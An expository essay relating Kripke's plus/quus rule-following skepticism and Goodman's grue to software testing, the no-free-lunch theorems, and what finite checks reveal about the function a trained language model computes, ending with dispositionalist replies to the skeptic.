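# Rule-following skepticism and what finite tests show about the function a trained model computes

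## Quus, grue and the finite test suite

Rule-following skepticism is the view that no fact about a person settles which rule the person is following, or what the person means by a word. Saul Kripke gave the view its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings without endorsing it. Nelson Goodman had raised a related puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), about which predictions a body of evidence supports. Both puzzles start from the observation that any finite list of examples fits many general rules, which give different results for cases outside the list. This matters in practice to people who train AI models to write code and solve mathematical problems, since they judge the models' work by finite lists of checks.

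Suppose a program, add(a, b), is meant to add two whole numbers. Its author checks it with a test suite, a finite set of inputs with required outputs. The suite covers a few dozen pairs, with no input above 56. For example, 2 and 2 should give 4, 12 and 10 should give 22, and 55 and 55 should give 110. Here are two programs that pass.

```
def add(a, b):
    return a + b

def add(a, b):
    if a < 57 and b < 57:
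        return a + b
    return 5
```

Suppose one program adds any two non-negative whole numbers, while a second adds them only if both are below 57 and otherwise returns 5. Given 68 and 57, the first returns 125 and the second returns 5. The programs agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, so both would pass a test suite made up of those pairs. They disagree on every other pair, because a sum with a term of 57 or more can't equal 5. The second program therefore computes a rival function, one that agrees with the intended function on every tested input and differs on some other input. The second program would fail a test that included a number above 56, but a third program with a cutoff higher than both numbers in that test would pass.

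Developers also use checks of this kind to train language models. A language model is a neural network whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) determine how probable each next piece of text is, given the text so far. In training, the model receives a problem and usually samples several answers, producing each one piece by piece according to those probabilities. An automatic checker then scores each answer. For code, the checker runs the program on a test suite and commonly gives 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with an answer key. A training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make answers with better scores more probable and answers with worse scores less probable. If the score depends only on the tests, both versions of add earn the same score. If the model writes the honest version far more often, the cause is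 something other than the score, such as the human-written code from which the model learned earlier.

When a model writes code, the tests check a program that anyone can read. If the model instead answers sums directly, the tests check the model itself, and no line of source code states which answer it gives to each question. This second case is closer to Kripke's example, which is also about someone who answers sums.

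### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. The exact figure does not matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out, some such limit always exists, because people are finite and the numbers are not. The person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic objects that the answer should be 5. By "plus," the skeptic suggests, the person has all along meant a different function, quus, which has this definition:

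x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The second line applies whenever either number is 57 or more, so 2 quus 90 is also 5. If the person meant quus, anyone who wants to keep using the word the same way should answer 5 to the new question.

Every sum the person has ever done fits the suggestion. The person can't reply that some earlier instruction covered 68 + 57, since by hypothesis it never came up. The person meant to apply the same function as before, but the skeptic asks which function that was. The past supplied, in Kripke's words, "only a finite number of examples" (quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*). Complaining that quus is odd doesn't help either, because it is exactly as well defined as addition, as a University of Notre Dame course handout (2009) points out.

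Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but he argues that if it is false, some fact must make it false. The skeptic in his book looks for that fact in the person's past behavior, mental images, dispositions and much else, and doesn't find it. Kripke calls the conclusion, that nobody means anything by any word, intolerable. He then appeals to the agreement of a community to offer a way of living with the argument.

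The skeptic questions what a speaker means by "+", not the arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is correct. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone thinks or means, and the skeptic accepts that. In the metalinguistic sense, 125 is the correct reply to "68 + 57" only if the speaker means addition by "+", which is what the skeptic doubts.

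Numbers make the example precise, but a similar one can be built with any word. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls Kripke's "tabair," which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is there. If someone has never been to the Eiffel Tower, everything they have called a "table" was also a tabair.

### Green and grue

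In Goodman's example, every emerald examined before a certain time t is green, which seems to be good evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman then introduces the predicate "grue," which is true of green things examined before t and of blue things not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is therefore also grue, so the same observations are instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." For an emerald not examined before t, the first generalization predicts green and the second predicts blue.

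Under Goodman's definition, a grue stone can keep the same color throughout, though many retellings have grue things turn from green to blue at t. If all emeralds were grue, the green ones would all be ones examined before t.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is equally consistent with two or more incompatible hypotheses. According to Kowalenko's *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, Goodman concluded that anything confirms anything if predicates can be chosen freely. Since people plainly do learn from experience, Goodman inferred that observed cases make a generalization more credible for only some predicates, and the problem became to say which.

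The structure carries over to testing almost unchanged. If we replace "examined before t" with "in the test suite," the counterpart of a grue emerald is a program that gives the right answer to each tested input and something else to all the rest. One example is a program that stores the suite's answers in a table and returns 5 for any other input.

### Two different questions

Yablo's *The Kripkenstein Paradox* (2011) compares the two puzzles with an older one from David Hume. Hume asked why the future should resemble the past. Goodman grants that it does and asks why the resemblance should be in respect of green rather than grue. Kripke asks why the word "green," as a given person uses it, should not be true of the unexamined blue emeralds. Kripke himself contrasted his puzzle with Goodman's, in a passage that Hacking (1993) discusses in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*. Goodman's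 question is whether grass, which has been grue so far, will remain grue, while Kripke's is whether "green" meant grue all along, in which case the sky should be called "green" from now on.

Goodman asks which of two hypotheses the evidence supports. More observations of the right sort would help, and after t one can look at new emeralds. Kripke's skeptic grants the person all the evidence there is, including perfect memory and full access to every fact about their own mind and behavior. Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, quotes Kripke's remark that not "even what an omniscient God would know" could settle whether the person meant plus or quus. The skeptic denies that there is any fact about which one the person meant, and the talk of knowing only dramatizes this.

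Hannah Ginsborg, whom Miller is answering, thinks the talk of knowing is more than a dramatic device. On her reading, a person who means something by "+" must know that 125 is the answer that accords with their earlier uses of it. The skeptic shows that the person does not know this, and so does not mean anything by "+". That would bring Kripke's argument closer to traditional doubts about evidence. Miller's reading has clearer support in the text, since Kripke writes that the challenge is "not really an epistemological one." Kripke's argument differs from Goodman's on either reading, because the skeptic still concludes that the person does not mean anything, and Goodman's argument contains no such step.

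Kowalenko poses a bigger challenge to the separation, arguing that both puzzles are cases of a third. Hilary Putnam had argued that one can change what the words of a language refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence, so that nothing fixes the intended reference. Grue and quus both look like products of such a change, put together from familiar materials, and Kowalenko concludes that the puzzles need a single solution. Kripke suspected that nobody could treat Goodman's problem seriously without taking up Wittgenstein's. Kowalenko may well be right about where the puzzles come from, but they still pose two separate questions because different things count as answering them, which is rather clear in the case of a trained model.

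Suppose a model has answered every sum on its answer key correctly, and every number on the key is below 57. Goodman's question, applied to this case, is what the model will do on untested inputs, which can be found out for any one input by running the model. Kripke's question is what makes it true that the model follows plus rather than quus. Running it on 68 + 57 does not settle that. An output of 5 could be a mistake in following plus or the correct answer under quus, and an output of 125 could be the correct answer under plus or a mistake in following quus. A complete record of what the model would output for every pair of numbers would answer Goodman's question, but it would not show which outputs are mistakes. Kripke thought that such a record would not determine the rule, though philosophers still disagree about this.

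The skeptic's question arises for a model even if the model means nothing by "+." Developers call some of a model's sums errors, and an error is a departure from a standard. We can ask which standard applies, and what makes it apply, without assuming that the model has a mind.

### Kripke's two conditions

Kripke sets two conditions for any fact meant to answer the skeptic. First, the fact must pick out the right function, making 125 the correct response to 68 + 57 and the sum the correct response for every other pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition and reports that most philosophers accept it. Second, the fact must show why the person is justified in answering 125. An account that explained only what caused the person to say "125" would leave the answer as arbitrary as the skeptic says it is.

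Philosophers disagree about how much this demand for justification, often called the normativity condition, requires. Many read Kripke as saying that meaning creates obligations. On this reading, someone who means plus *ought* to say 125, and no description of what the person does or would do can establish that "ought." Jerry Fodor, Anandi Hattiangadi and others deny that meaning is normative in this sense. They hold that a word can have conditions of correct use without obliging anyone to follow them. Martin Kusch takes the condition to require that the state of meaning plus guide the speaker and justify both the answer and the way the speaker reaches it. José Zalabardo takes it to require that the speaker consciously engage with the facts that determine what is correct.

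The choice of version matters a good deal when the subject is a model. Zalabardo's version could hardly apply to a system that was not conscious. If meaning creates obligations that no description can capture, no measurement of weights or outputs, however detailed, will meet the condition. The mildest version requires only a distinction between correct outputs and outputs that merely occur. This adds little to the extensionality condition, which already refers to correct responses. Anyone who marks a model's answers has to rely on this mildest version.

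### Function, algorithm and rule

In everyday talk, people often use "function," "algorithm" and "rule" interchangeably, but doing so in arguments about models leads to mistakes. A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is the procedure that produces the outputs. A rule is the standard for whether an output is correct.

Two programs can compute the same function with different algorithms. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. Both return the same output for every list, but on an unfavorable list of 1,000 numbers, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000. Testing only their outputs cannot distinguish the two programs, but timing them or reading their code can.

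A third program also sorts but drops repeated entries. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3, where the other two return 1, 3, 3. The third program is faulty if the task was to put a list in order, but if the task was to list the distinct values in order, it is correct and the other two are faulty. Someone who knows exactly which function each program computes, and exactly how, still needs to know the task to tell which programs are wrong.

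The two versions of add are in the same position. The second computes quus without error, and it is a bad program because somebody wanted addition. The test suite records what that person wanted only for the pairs it lists.

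## The skeptic's case: no finite set of checks singles out one function

Quus is only one rival to addition, and an odd one. Counting gives a better idea of how many rivals a test suite fails to rule out. Suppose a shop's program says yes or no to refund requests based on four yes/no facts: whether the customer has a receipt, whether the purchase is less than 30 days old, whether the package is unopened, and whether the customer paid by card. These facts combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, so a table with 16 rows covers every possible request. Each row takes a yes or a no, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to fill in the table, each a different function.

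A test suite that covers ten of the 16 rows leaves six open, so 2^6 = 64 functions pass. On any untested row, 32 of those functions return yes and 32 return no, because either answer leaves 32 ways to fill the other five open rows. The passing functions therefore have no majority answer on any row the suite missed. An eleventh test would eliminate 32 functions, and the remaining 32 would split 16 to 16 on each row still untested. After 15 tests, two functions remain, and they differ on the last row.

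With 16 rows, it makes sense to test them all, but this soon becomes impossible in practice as the number of inputs grows. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers, a standard size in many programming languages, has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to test them all. Addition itself has infinitely many possible inputs, so no finite number of tests could cover them.

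### Three points and many curves

Most of the 65,536 refund policies look like arbitrary lists, but rival functions can also be regular ones, such as polynomials. Suppose the intended function doubles its input, and the tests check that it returns 2, 4 and 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The function 2x passes, and so does 2x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3), because at each tested input one of the three factors is zero, which makes the added product zero.

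| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 34 |

Multiplying the added product by a constant c gives a different function for each c, with the output 8 + 6c at x = 4. A polynomial through the same three points can therefore take any value at 4. With c = −1/2 the value is 5, the same answer that quus gives to 68 + 57. A fourth test at x = 4 would rule out all of these rivals, but multiplying the product by (x−4) would produce new ones that pass all four tests.

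Now suppose the tester already knows that the function is a polynomial of degree at most 2, with no power of x above x². Then 2x is the only function that passes the original three tests. If such a polynomial agrees with 2x at 1, 2 and 3, its difference from 2x has degree at most 2 and is zero at three inputs. A nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most two zeros, so the difference must be zero everywhere and the polynomial must be 2x. In general, d + 1 tests at different inputs determine a polynomial of degree at most d.

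The tests are the same in both cases, and only the class of functions has shrunk. Tests rule out members of a class, so whether exactly one remains depends on the class. The three tests can't support the degree bound itself, since some cubics pass them too. The bound has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what the function describes or who wrote it.

### What testing theorists found

Computer scientists in the 1970s asked when a set of passed tests would show that a program is correct. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one. Every program has a reliable set, because a single input on which the program fails is enough if it is wrong, and any set is enough if it is correct. But to pick the set this way, the tester would already have to know whether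 the program is wrong and, if so, an input on which it fails. Howden proved that no mechanical procedure can produce a reliable set for every program.

Others got further by restricting the class of programs. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set, and that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size. The refund table fits this pattern, since the base-2 logarithm of 65,536 is 16, the number of rows. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow noted that the general problem has no solution and turned to programs whose control structure can be modeled as a finite-state machine, a device that moves among a fixed number of internal states. If the tester also knows an upper limit on the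 number of states, finitely many tests are enough, as they are with the degree bound.

Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, expressed this dependence as a formula: hypotheses about the program plus success on the tests are equivalent to correctness. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. A tester who assumes the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes almost nothing has to test every instance of the specification, and there are usually infinitely many. Practical testing falls between these extremes, and Bernot complains that testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated.

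In 1983, Weyuker proposed judging a test suite by what a learning procedure infers from it. Bergadano and Gunetti's *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* presents the proposal this way: the procedure is given only the suite's inputs and the program's outputs on them, and the suite is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both the program under test and its specification. Whether a suite is adequate therefore depends on the learner. The suite for add from the previous section would be adequate for a learner that considers only a + b, a − b and a × b, but inadequate for one that might also infer quus. Bergadano and Gunetti therefore insist on fixing the class of possible programs beforehand.

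Bergadano and Gunetti also built a test generator on this idea. Given a program and a finite set of alternatives, the generator finds an alternative that passes all the tests so far, searches for an input on which the alternative and the program differ, and adds that input to the suite. It repeats this until every alternative that still passes computes the same function as the program. The generator thus uses the skeptic's rival functions to choose new tests. The process ends because the list of alternatives is finite. If the list included a version of quus for every possible cutoff, the process would go on forever.

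### Mutation testing and the competent programmer

Mutation testing, a widely known method of judging a test suite, depends on a more specific assumption about the class. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. If the suite is good, every mutant fails at least one test unless it computes the same function as the original. For the program that returns a + b, the test "2 and 2 give 4" exposes the mutant a − b, which returns 0, but not a × b or a + a, which both return 4. The test "12 and 10 give 22" exposes both of these, since they return 120 and 24.

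Mutation testing uses small changes to a program, but these cover only a tiny part of what could be wrong with it, so the method needs a reason to ignore the rest. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives the first part of that reason, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to correct. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes the second part, the coupling effect, which is that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones.

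Budd and colleagues constructed a case in which exposing every mutant is not enough to establish that a program is correct. Like the refund table, it has four yes/no conditions and 16 rows. One program takes a certain action when conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer, and another takes it when conditions 2 and 4 have the same answer. Eight tests are enough to expose every mutant of the first program, yet the second program gives the right result on all eight and the wrong result on the other eight rows. Budd and colleagues knew of no way to establish correctness in such a case short of trying every row. They proved that mutation tests suffice for tables of this kind if no two rules in the table call for the same actions, but this condition again restricts the class.

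If a programmer had written the version of add with the cutoff at 57, mutation testing would very likely catch it. One mutant changes the first 57 to 58. It differs from the original only when a is 57 and b is below 57, so a test suite that separates the two must include a pair such as 57 and 10. The correct output for that pair is 67, but the program returns 5. The method works here because the tester can alter the odd condition in the program's text. When a model answers sums directly, there is no such text and no programmer whose competence one could rely on. When a model writes code, the competent programmer hypothesis becomes a claim about the model, and evidence about human programmers does not establish it.

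Even for ordinary programs, testers can't always find the right tests mechanically. Budd and colleagues proved that if a procedure could generate tests that separate a program from every program in a class that behaves differently, it could also decide whether any program in the class is equivalent to the first, since one could run both on the tests and compare the results. For most programming languages, no procedure can decide equivalence in general. The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) describes how research moved from ideal criteria toward usable approximations.

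### No free lunch

Machine-learning theorists have used the count of surviving functions to prove a result about learning. A learning algorithm sees some rows of a table and guesses the rest, and its score is its accuracy on the unseen rows. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for this kind of learning shows that every algorithm has the same average score across all possible functions. With yes/no answers, that average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

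The refund table shows why. Sixty-four functions fit its ten tested rows. Whatever an algorithm guesses for the six untested rows, one of these functions agrees with all six guesses, 6 agree with five, 15 with four, 20 with three, 15 with two, 6 with one, and one with none. On average, a function agrees with three. Each function has a counterpart that gives the same answers on the tested rows and the opposite answer on every untested row, so the algorithm gets as many guesses wrong on the counterpart as it gets right on the original.

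Researchers, including Wolpert, have described no-free-lunch theorems as a formal version of Hume's problem of induction. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalize Goodman's riddle instead. The partner function with reversed answers is built the same way as grue. Like Goodman, Lauc sees the problem as data fitting too many generalizations, and adds that the theorem does not rule out learning from data.

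Lauc is right about how the rival functions are built, but averaging over every function with equal weight adds an assumption that Goodman did not need, namely that every way of filling in the unseen rows is equally likely. The unseen answers are then like fresh coin tosses, and the seen rows carry no information about them. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls this assumption question-begging because it describes a world in which learning is impossible from the start. Such a world also fits Hume's doubt about whether unobserved cases resemble observed ones at all.

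The assumption matters because the averaging result holds for very few smaller sets of functions. As Lauc notes, it holds only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that rearranging a function's outputs among its inputs always produces another function in the set. The set of polynomials of degree at most 2 is not closed under permutation, because exchanging the outputs of 2x at 3 and 4 gives a function that is no longer such a polynomial.

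Sterkenburg relies on one of the other no-free-lunch results, which don't use equal weights. According to this result, every learning algorithm will very probably do badly on some possible source of data. This shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, something besides the data that makes it extend the data one way and not another, but Sterkenburg denies that it shows much more. Dotan inferred from Wolpert's theorem that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy unless one makes assumptions about the problem, and then argued that values unrelated to truth are natural candidates to guide the choice of hypothesis. Sterkenburg replies that people can choose assumptions because they think them true of the subject at hand.

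He illustrates this with crystals. Suppose a chemist finds that a sample of some salt has a certain crystal form, and already has good reason to believe that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. The chemist can then infer from this single sample that all samples of the salt probably have that form. If someone asks for a justification of the background belief that takes nothing for granted, Hume's argument suggests that there isn't one. Sterkenburg points out that values unrelated to truth could not supply it either, though he agrees that practical considerations such as the amount of computation required also influence which assumptions people build in.

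Someone testing add is in the same position as the chemist. A few dozen passed tests can make it very likely that a program adds, given what the tester knows about how people write such programs. The tests alone don't provide this support, because they fit quus as well as plus, but that is no reason to think quus is as likely as plus.

### The statistical reply

Testers can also avoid assuming anything about the class if they settle for a limit on how often the program fails. Suppose they draw 1,000 inputs at random and the program passes them all. If the program failed on a share p of inputs drawn this way, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

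This is a strong reply because it holds for any program, including quus. If the testers draw both numbers evenly from 0 to 99, quus agrees with addition on 57 × 57 of the 10,000 pairs, or about 32%, so its chance of passing ten tests is about 1 in 76,000. The skeptic's rival functions seem much less of a threat when the tester chooses inputs from the range where they give wrong answers.

A rate of 0.3% can still be too high, as it would allow 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the tests come from a log of real requests in which only one pair in 100,000 contains a number of 57 or more. Quus would pass all 1,000 tests about 99% of the time. The limit would be correct, since quus would fail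 on only 0.001% of such requests, but a user who started adding numbers of 57 or more would get 5 every time.

No way of drawing the inputs avoids this completely, because no probability distribution spreads evenly over all the whole numbers. Under any distribution, numbers beyond some point come up as rarely as one likes, and a version of quus with its cutoff at that point will almost certainly pass. Sterkenburg observes that the assumption that inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution is implausible for some real problems, and that theorists surely adopt it partly for mathematical convenience. One of his examples is a 1989 neural network that learned to read handwritten digits from zip codes on mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Its designers reported errors on styles of handwriting that the training data lacked.

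The calculation also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the program. A program that looks up the 1,000 tested answers is certain to pass, whatever its failure rate. If training selects a program from 65,536 candidates, fixed before anyone draws the tests, the same 1,000 passes limit the failure rate to about 1.4% instead of 0.3%. The limit grows with the number of candidates, and if the candidates are unrestricted, there is no limit. Learning theorists can prove guarantees for algorithms that train on their data, but as Sterkenburg explains, those guarantees require a class of candidates with limited complexity. The statistical reply therefore needs assumptions about the class unless developers kept the tests out of training.

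### Finite success in language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They take from Wittgenstein the idea that the use of an expression fixes its meaning. Language models learn from records of how people use words, so they treat the training data as the counterpart of the finite list of sums in Kripke's example. If such a list does not justify one continuation over another, correct answers on examples like the training data do not show that a model has acquired the rule.

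Barman and colleagues object that the usual remedy, testing the model on examples unlike its training data, is also finite. A model that learned from sums of up to 20 digits and then passes a test with 25 digits has been checked on more sums, but still on a finite number of them. They add that many tests of this kind stay close to the training data, so a model can do well on them and still fail on examples that differ more.

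Barman and colleagues rightly conclude from this that finite success does not by itself establish that a model has acquired a rule. They also conclude that we should not expect models to have learned to follow rules from finite use, but this does not follow from Kripke's argument. People have also done only finitely many sums, and the same reasoning would lead us to expect them to go wrong on larger ones. If the evidence fits both plus and quus, the learner may still have settled on plus. Predicting failure requires evidence about particular models, and they do offer some, from experiments in which accuracy falls sharply as sums get longer.

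Barman and colleagues propose that evaluators test for abstraction, which means replacing the particular numbers in a problem with variables to get a general formula, and recursion, which means repeatedly applying a procedure to its own output. An evaluator can learn more from one formula than from many numerical answers, because a formula such as (a − b − c) × d is meant to cover every set of values. Still, the evaluator sees only finitely many formulas and applications of them. Barman and colleagues also stress that a model can write the correct formula and then apply it incorrectly.

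### Learning in the limit

Barman and colleagues consider an objection from formal learning theory. A learner that cannot prove any generalization from finite data may still be guaranteed to reach the right one eventually. This is called learning in the limit. After some point the learner's guess is correct and never changes again, although the learner may not know it has reached that point. On this uncertainty, Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has found the answer.

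Schulte applies the idea to emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some switching time t. One learner guesses "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, then switches to the grue hypothesis that fits. Another always guesses that the switch to blue is about to come. The first learner ends up with the truth in every case. If all emeralds are green, the second never does, because it keeps postponing the switch. This result favors the first learner without assuming that green is a more natural predicate than grue.

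The same reasoning works for addition. Suppose the target is either plus or a version of quus with some unknown cutoff, and examples with correct answers arrive in order of size. A learner that guesses plus until it meets an exception will change its guess at most once and end up with the right function. Yet no finite test suite separates plus from every version of quus. Bergadano and Gunetti report from earlier research that many simple classes of programs are likewise easy to identify in the limit even where no finite adequate test set exists. Such a guarantee sets no time by which the learner will be right, so it is little help to a developer who has to decide today whether to use a program.

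The guarantee also depends on which sequences of observations are possible, as Schulte says, mentioning versions of the riddle in which the same analysis supports projecting grue from a sample of green emeralds. Barman and colleagues accept that one can learn a universal claim in the limit with a single change of mind, by assuming it true until a counterexample appears. They object that this presupposes that the terms in the claim keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which Kripke's skeptic disputes. If "+" might have meant quus all along, the learner can't tell whether the next example confirms or contradicts the old hypothesis.

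Their objection succeeds against someone who offers learning in the limit as an answer to Kripke. It is weaker against someone who only wants to know what a model will output. That person takes the meaning of "+" for granted and is asking Goodman's question, and Schulte's argument gives them a reason to guess plus first.

### Instructions need reading too

In every case so far, the tests singled out a function only when combined with something extra, such as a degree bound, a list of candidates or a specification. Kripke next asks how that extra item gets its meaning. Suppose the person who answers 125 objects that they learned a procedure and never relied on examples alone. To add x and y, they count out x marbles, count out y more, push the two heaps together and count the result.

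Kripke's skeptic replies that the person has also applied the word "count" only finitely many times, so perhaps by "count" they meant "quount." To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone formed the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more items. Then the result is 5. A person who quounts can follow the marble procedure exactly and get 5 for 68 + 57.

The same reply applies to a more formal definition. Two equations define addition for the whole numbers from 0 up: x + 0 = x, and x + (the number after y) = the number after (x + y). On the ordinary reading, they rule out quus. By the second equation, 2 + 57 must be one more than 2 + 56, whereas 2 quus 56 is 58 and 2 quus 57 is 5. But the equations are supposed to hold for every x and y, and Kripke suggests that "every" might have meant "every number below h," where h is larger than any number to which the person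 has yet applied such a law. On that reading, the equations don't constrain larger numbers. The formulas that Barman and colleagues ask models to write are open to the same doubt, since the output a + b shows only which symbols a model produces, not what it does with "+" on large numbers.

Programmers know a harmless version of this problem. When a is 2,147,483,647 and b is 1, a + b gives −2,147,483,648 in Java, if both are standard 32-bit integers, and 2,147,483,648 in Python. The text "a + b" therefore describes different functions depending on the language. The programmer has to consult the language's manual to know which, but the skeptic will then ask what fixes the meaning of the manual.

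Wittgenstein saw that if understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, that is, replacing one expression of the rule with another, each new expression would need interpreting too, and no rule could ever determine what anyone should do. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people do when they follow the rule or break it.

A learning algorithm that can produce only polynomials of degree at most 2 will return 2x from the three tests above, whether or not anyone has described its limits in words. A calculator shows 125 for 68 + 57 without first looking up what "+" means. If such facts fix a rule, they are facts about how a system works and what it would do with inputs it has never received, and the skeptic can't dismiss them merely by reinterpreting another sentence.

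## The reply from dispositions: the rule is fixed by what the system would do

A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes. A glass that is never struck is still fragile, because it would break if someone struck it.

Some philosophers answer Kripke's skeptic by appealing to dispositions. They agree that a person's past sums fit both plus and quus, but say the person was already disposed to give a particular answer to 68 + 57 before anyone asked. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of two people, Don and Van, who have never added a number above 56 and have agreed on every sum so far. If asked for 68 + 57, Don would say 125 and Van would say 5. According to dispositionalism, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed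 to answer with the sum, so Don means plus and Van means quus.

Dispositionalists want to explain what meaning consists in, so they accept that they can't use the notion of meaning when they describe the dispositions. Guardo (2021) stresses this restriction in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. Dispositionalists can say that Don is disposed to write 125 when he sees 68 + 57, but not that he is disposed to answer correctly, because which answer is correct depends on what he means. Kripke objected that dispositions cover too few cases (the finitude problem), that they include dispositions to make mistakes (the error problem), and that they concern what people will do, whereas meaning concerns what people should do (the normativity problem).

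### Numbers too large to add

Some numbers are so long that Don would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to give their sum. The skeptic can therefore move the cutoff in quus past every number Don could ever add. Don's dispositions then fit the new quus as well as they fit plus. Guardo adds that Don could have infinitely many dispositions involving "+" that still cover only a finite part of addition. For example, he could be disposed to answer 4 to 2 + 2 at each of infinitely many places.

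Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions extend to cases that will never occur. A glass would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, but we can still say it would break if someone struck it there. Blackburn thought Don's dispositions extend in the same way. The answer Don would accept when adding huge numbers is the one he would reach by repeating his usual procedures enough times.

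The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the word "procedures," since using a procedure is already following a rule, and the skeptic doubts that Don follows any. It also reports Paul Boghossian's 2015 answer that the glass would have the same physical structure at Alpha Centauri as on Earth, while Don might need a brain the size of the universe to handle huge numbers. With that brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that he is therefore disposed to beat Carlsen now.

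Boghossian is right about the brain, but a dispositionalist could keep the brain as it is and imagine only a longer life and more paper. Guardo accepts that this version describes dispositions Don actually has. But he objects that more time and paper would not remove a persistent tendency to make mistakes, so the error problem remains.

C. B. Martin and John Heil offer another defense, suggesting that Don's short life and limited memory may mask a disposition to add any two numbers. A mask keeps a disposition from showing without removing it, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking when someone drops it. Handfield and Bird reply that a mask must come from outside the object. They compare two men who can both drink milk. Joon's body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so he mixes some into his drink, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes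 the enzyme, and nobody would describe him as lactose intolerant with built-in protection. The limits on Don's memory and lifespan are likewise internal to him, so on this argument he lacks the disposition to add huge numbers. Michael Fara disagrees that masks must be external, holding that some objects have both a disposition and an internal mask for it.

### Building large sums from small steps

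Jared Warren gave the most developed recent version of dispositionalism in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). As Guardo sets it out, Warren distinguishes simple, complex and composite dispositions. A person has a simple disposition to give an answer if they would give it directly, as with 2 + 2. They have a complex disposition to answer 3,997 to 1,091 + 2,906 if they would reach it by adding the digits column by column. They have a composite disposition to give the sum of numbers too long for them to finish adding, because they are disposed to add the digits in each column, and linking those steps together would produce the sum.

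This works because no step of long addition involves a large number. Each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. The largest total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the next carry is again 0 or 1. Someone with an ordinary brain who can handle those 200 cases and move one column to the left can do every step needed to add numbers of any length.

The skeptic can still propose a rival procedure that is the same up to some column Don would never reach and then writes only zeros. Warren's best answer is that how Don adds a column does not depend on how many columns came before it, which is a fact about Don as he is now. Guardo finds the strategy promising, and it seems to deal with Boghossian's objection about the brain. But it assumes that Don gets each column right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren admits that his answer to the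 finitude problem depends on an answer to the error problem.

### Mistakes that dispositions turn into correct answers

Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is adding badly. But if Smith's dispositions fix what "+" means for Smith, then it means a function like addition but without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. By the same reasoning, any systematic mistake would count as computing some other function correctly.

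Warren responds by counting only dispositions under normal conditions, in which nothing inside or outside the person interferes with their general mental functioning. In those conditions, the person must give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. The answer must also be stable, meaning the share of other answers approaches zero as the person repeats the problem. If Don is exhausted and answers 28 to 19 + 19, but answers 38 whenever he is rested and keeps answering 38 when he checks, Warren can call 28 a mistake.

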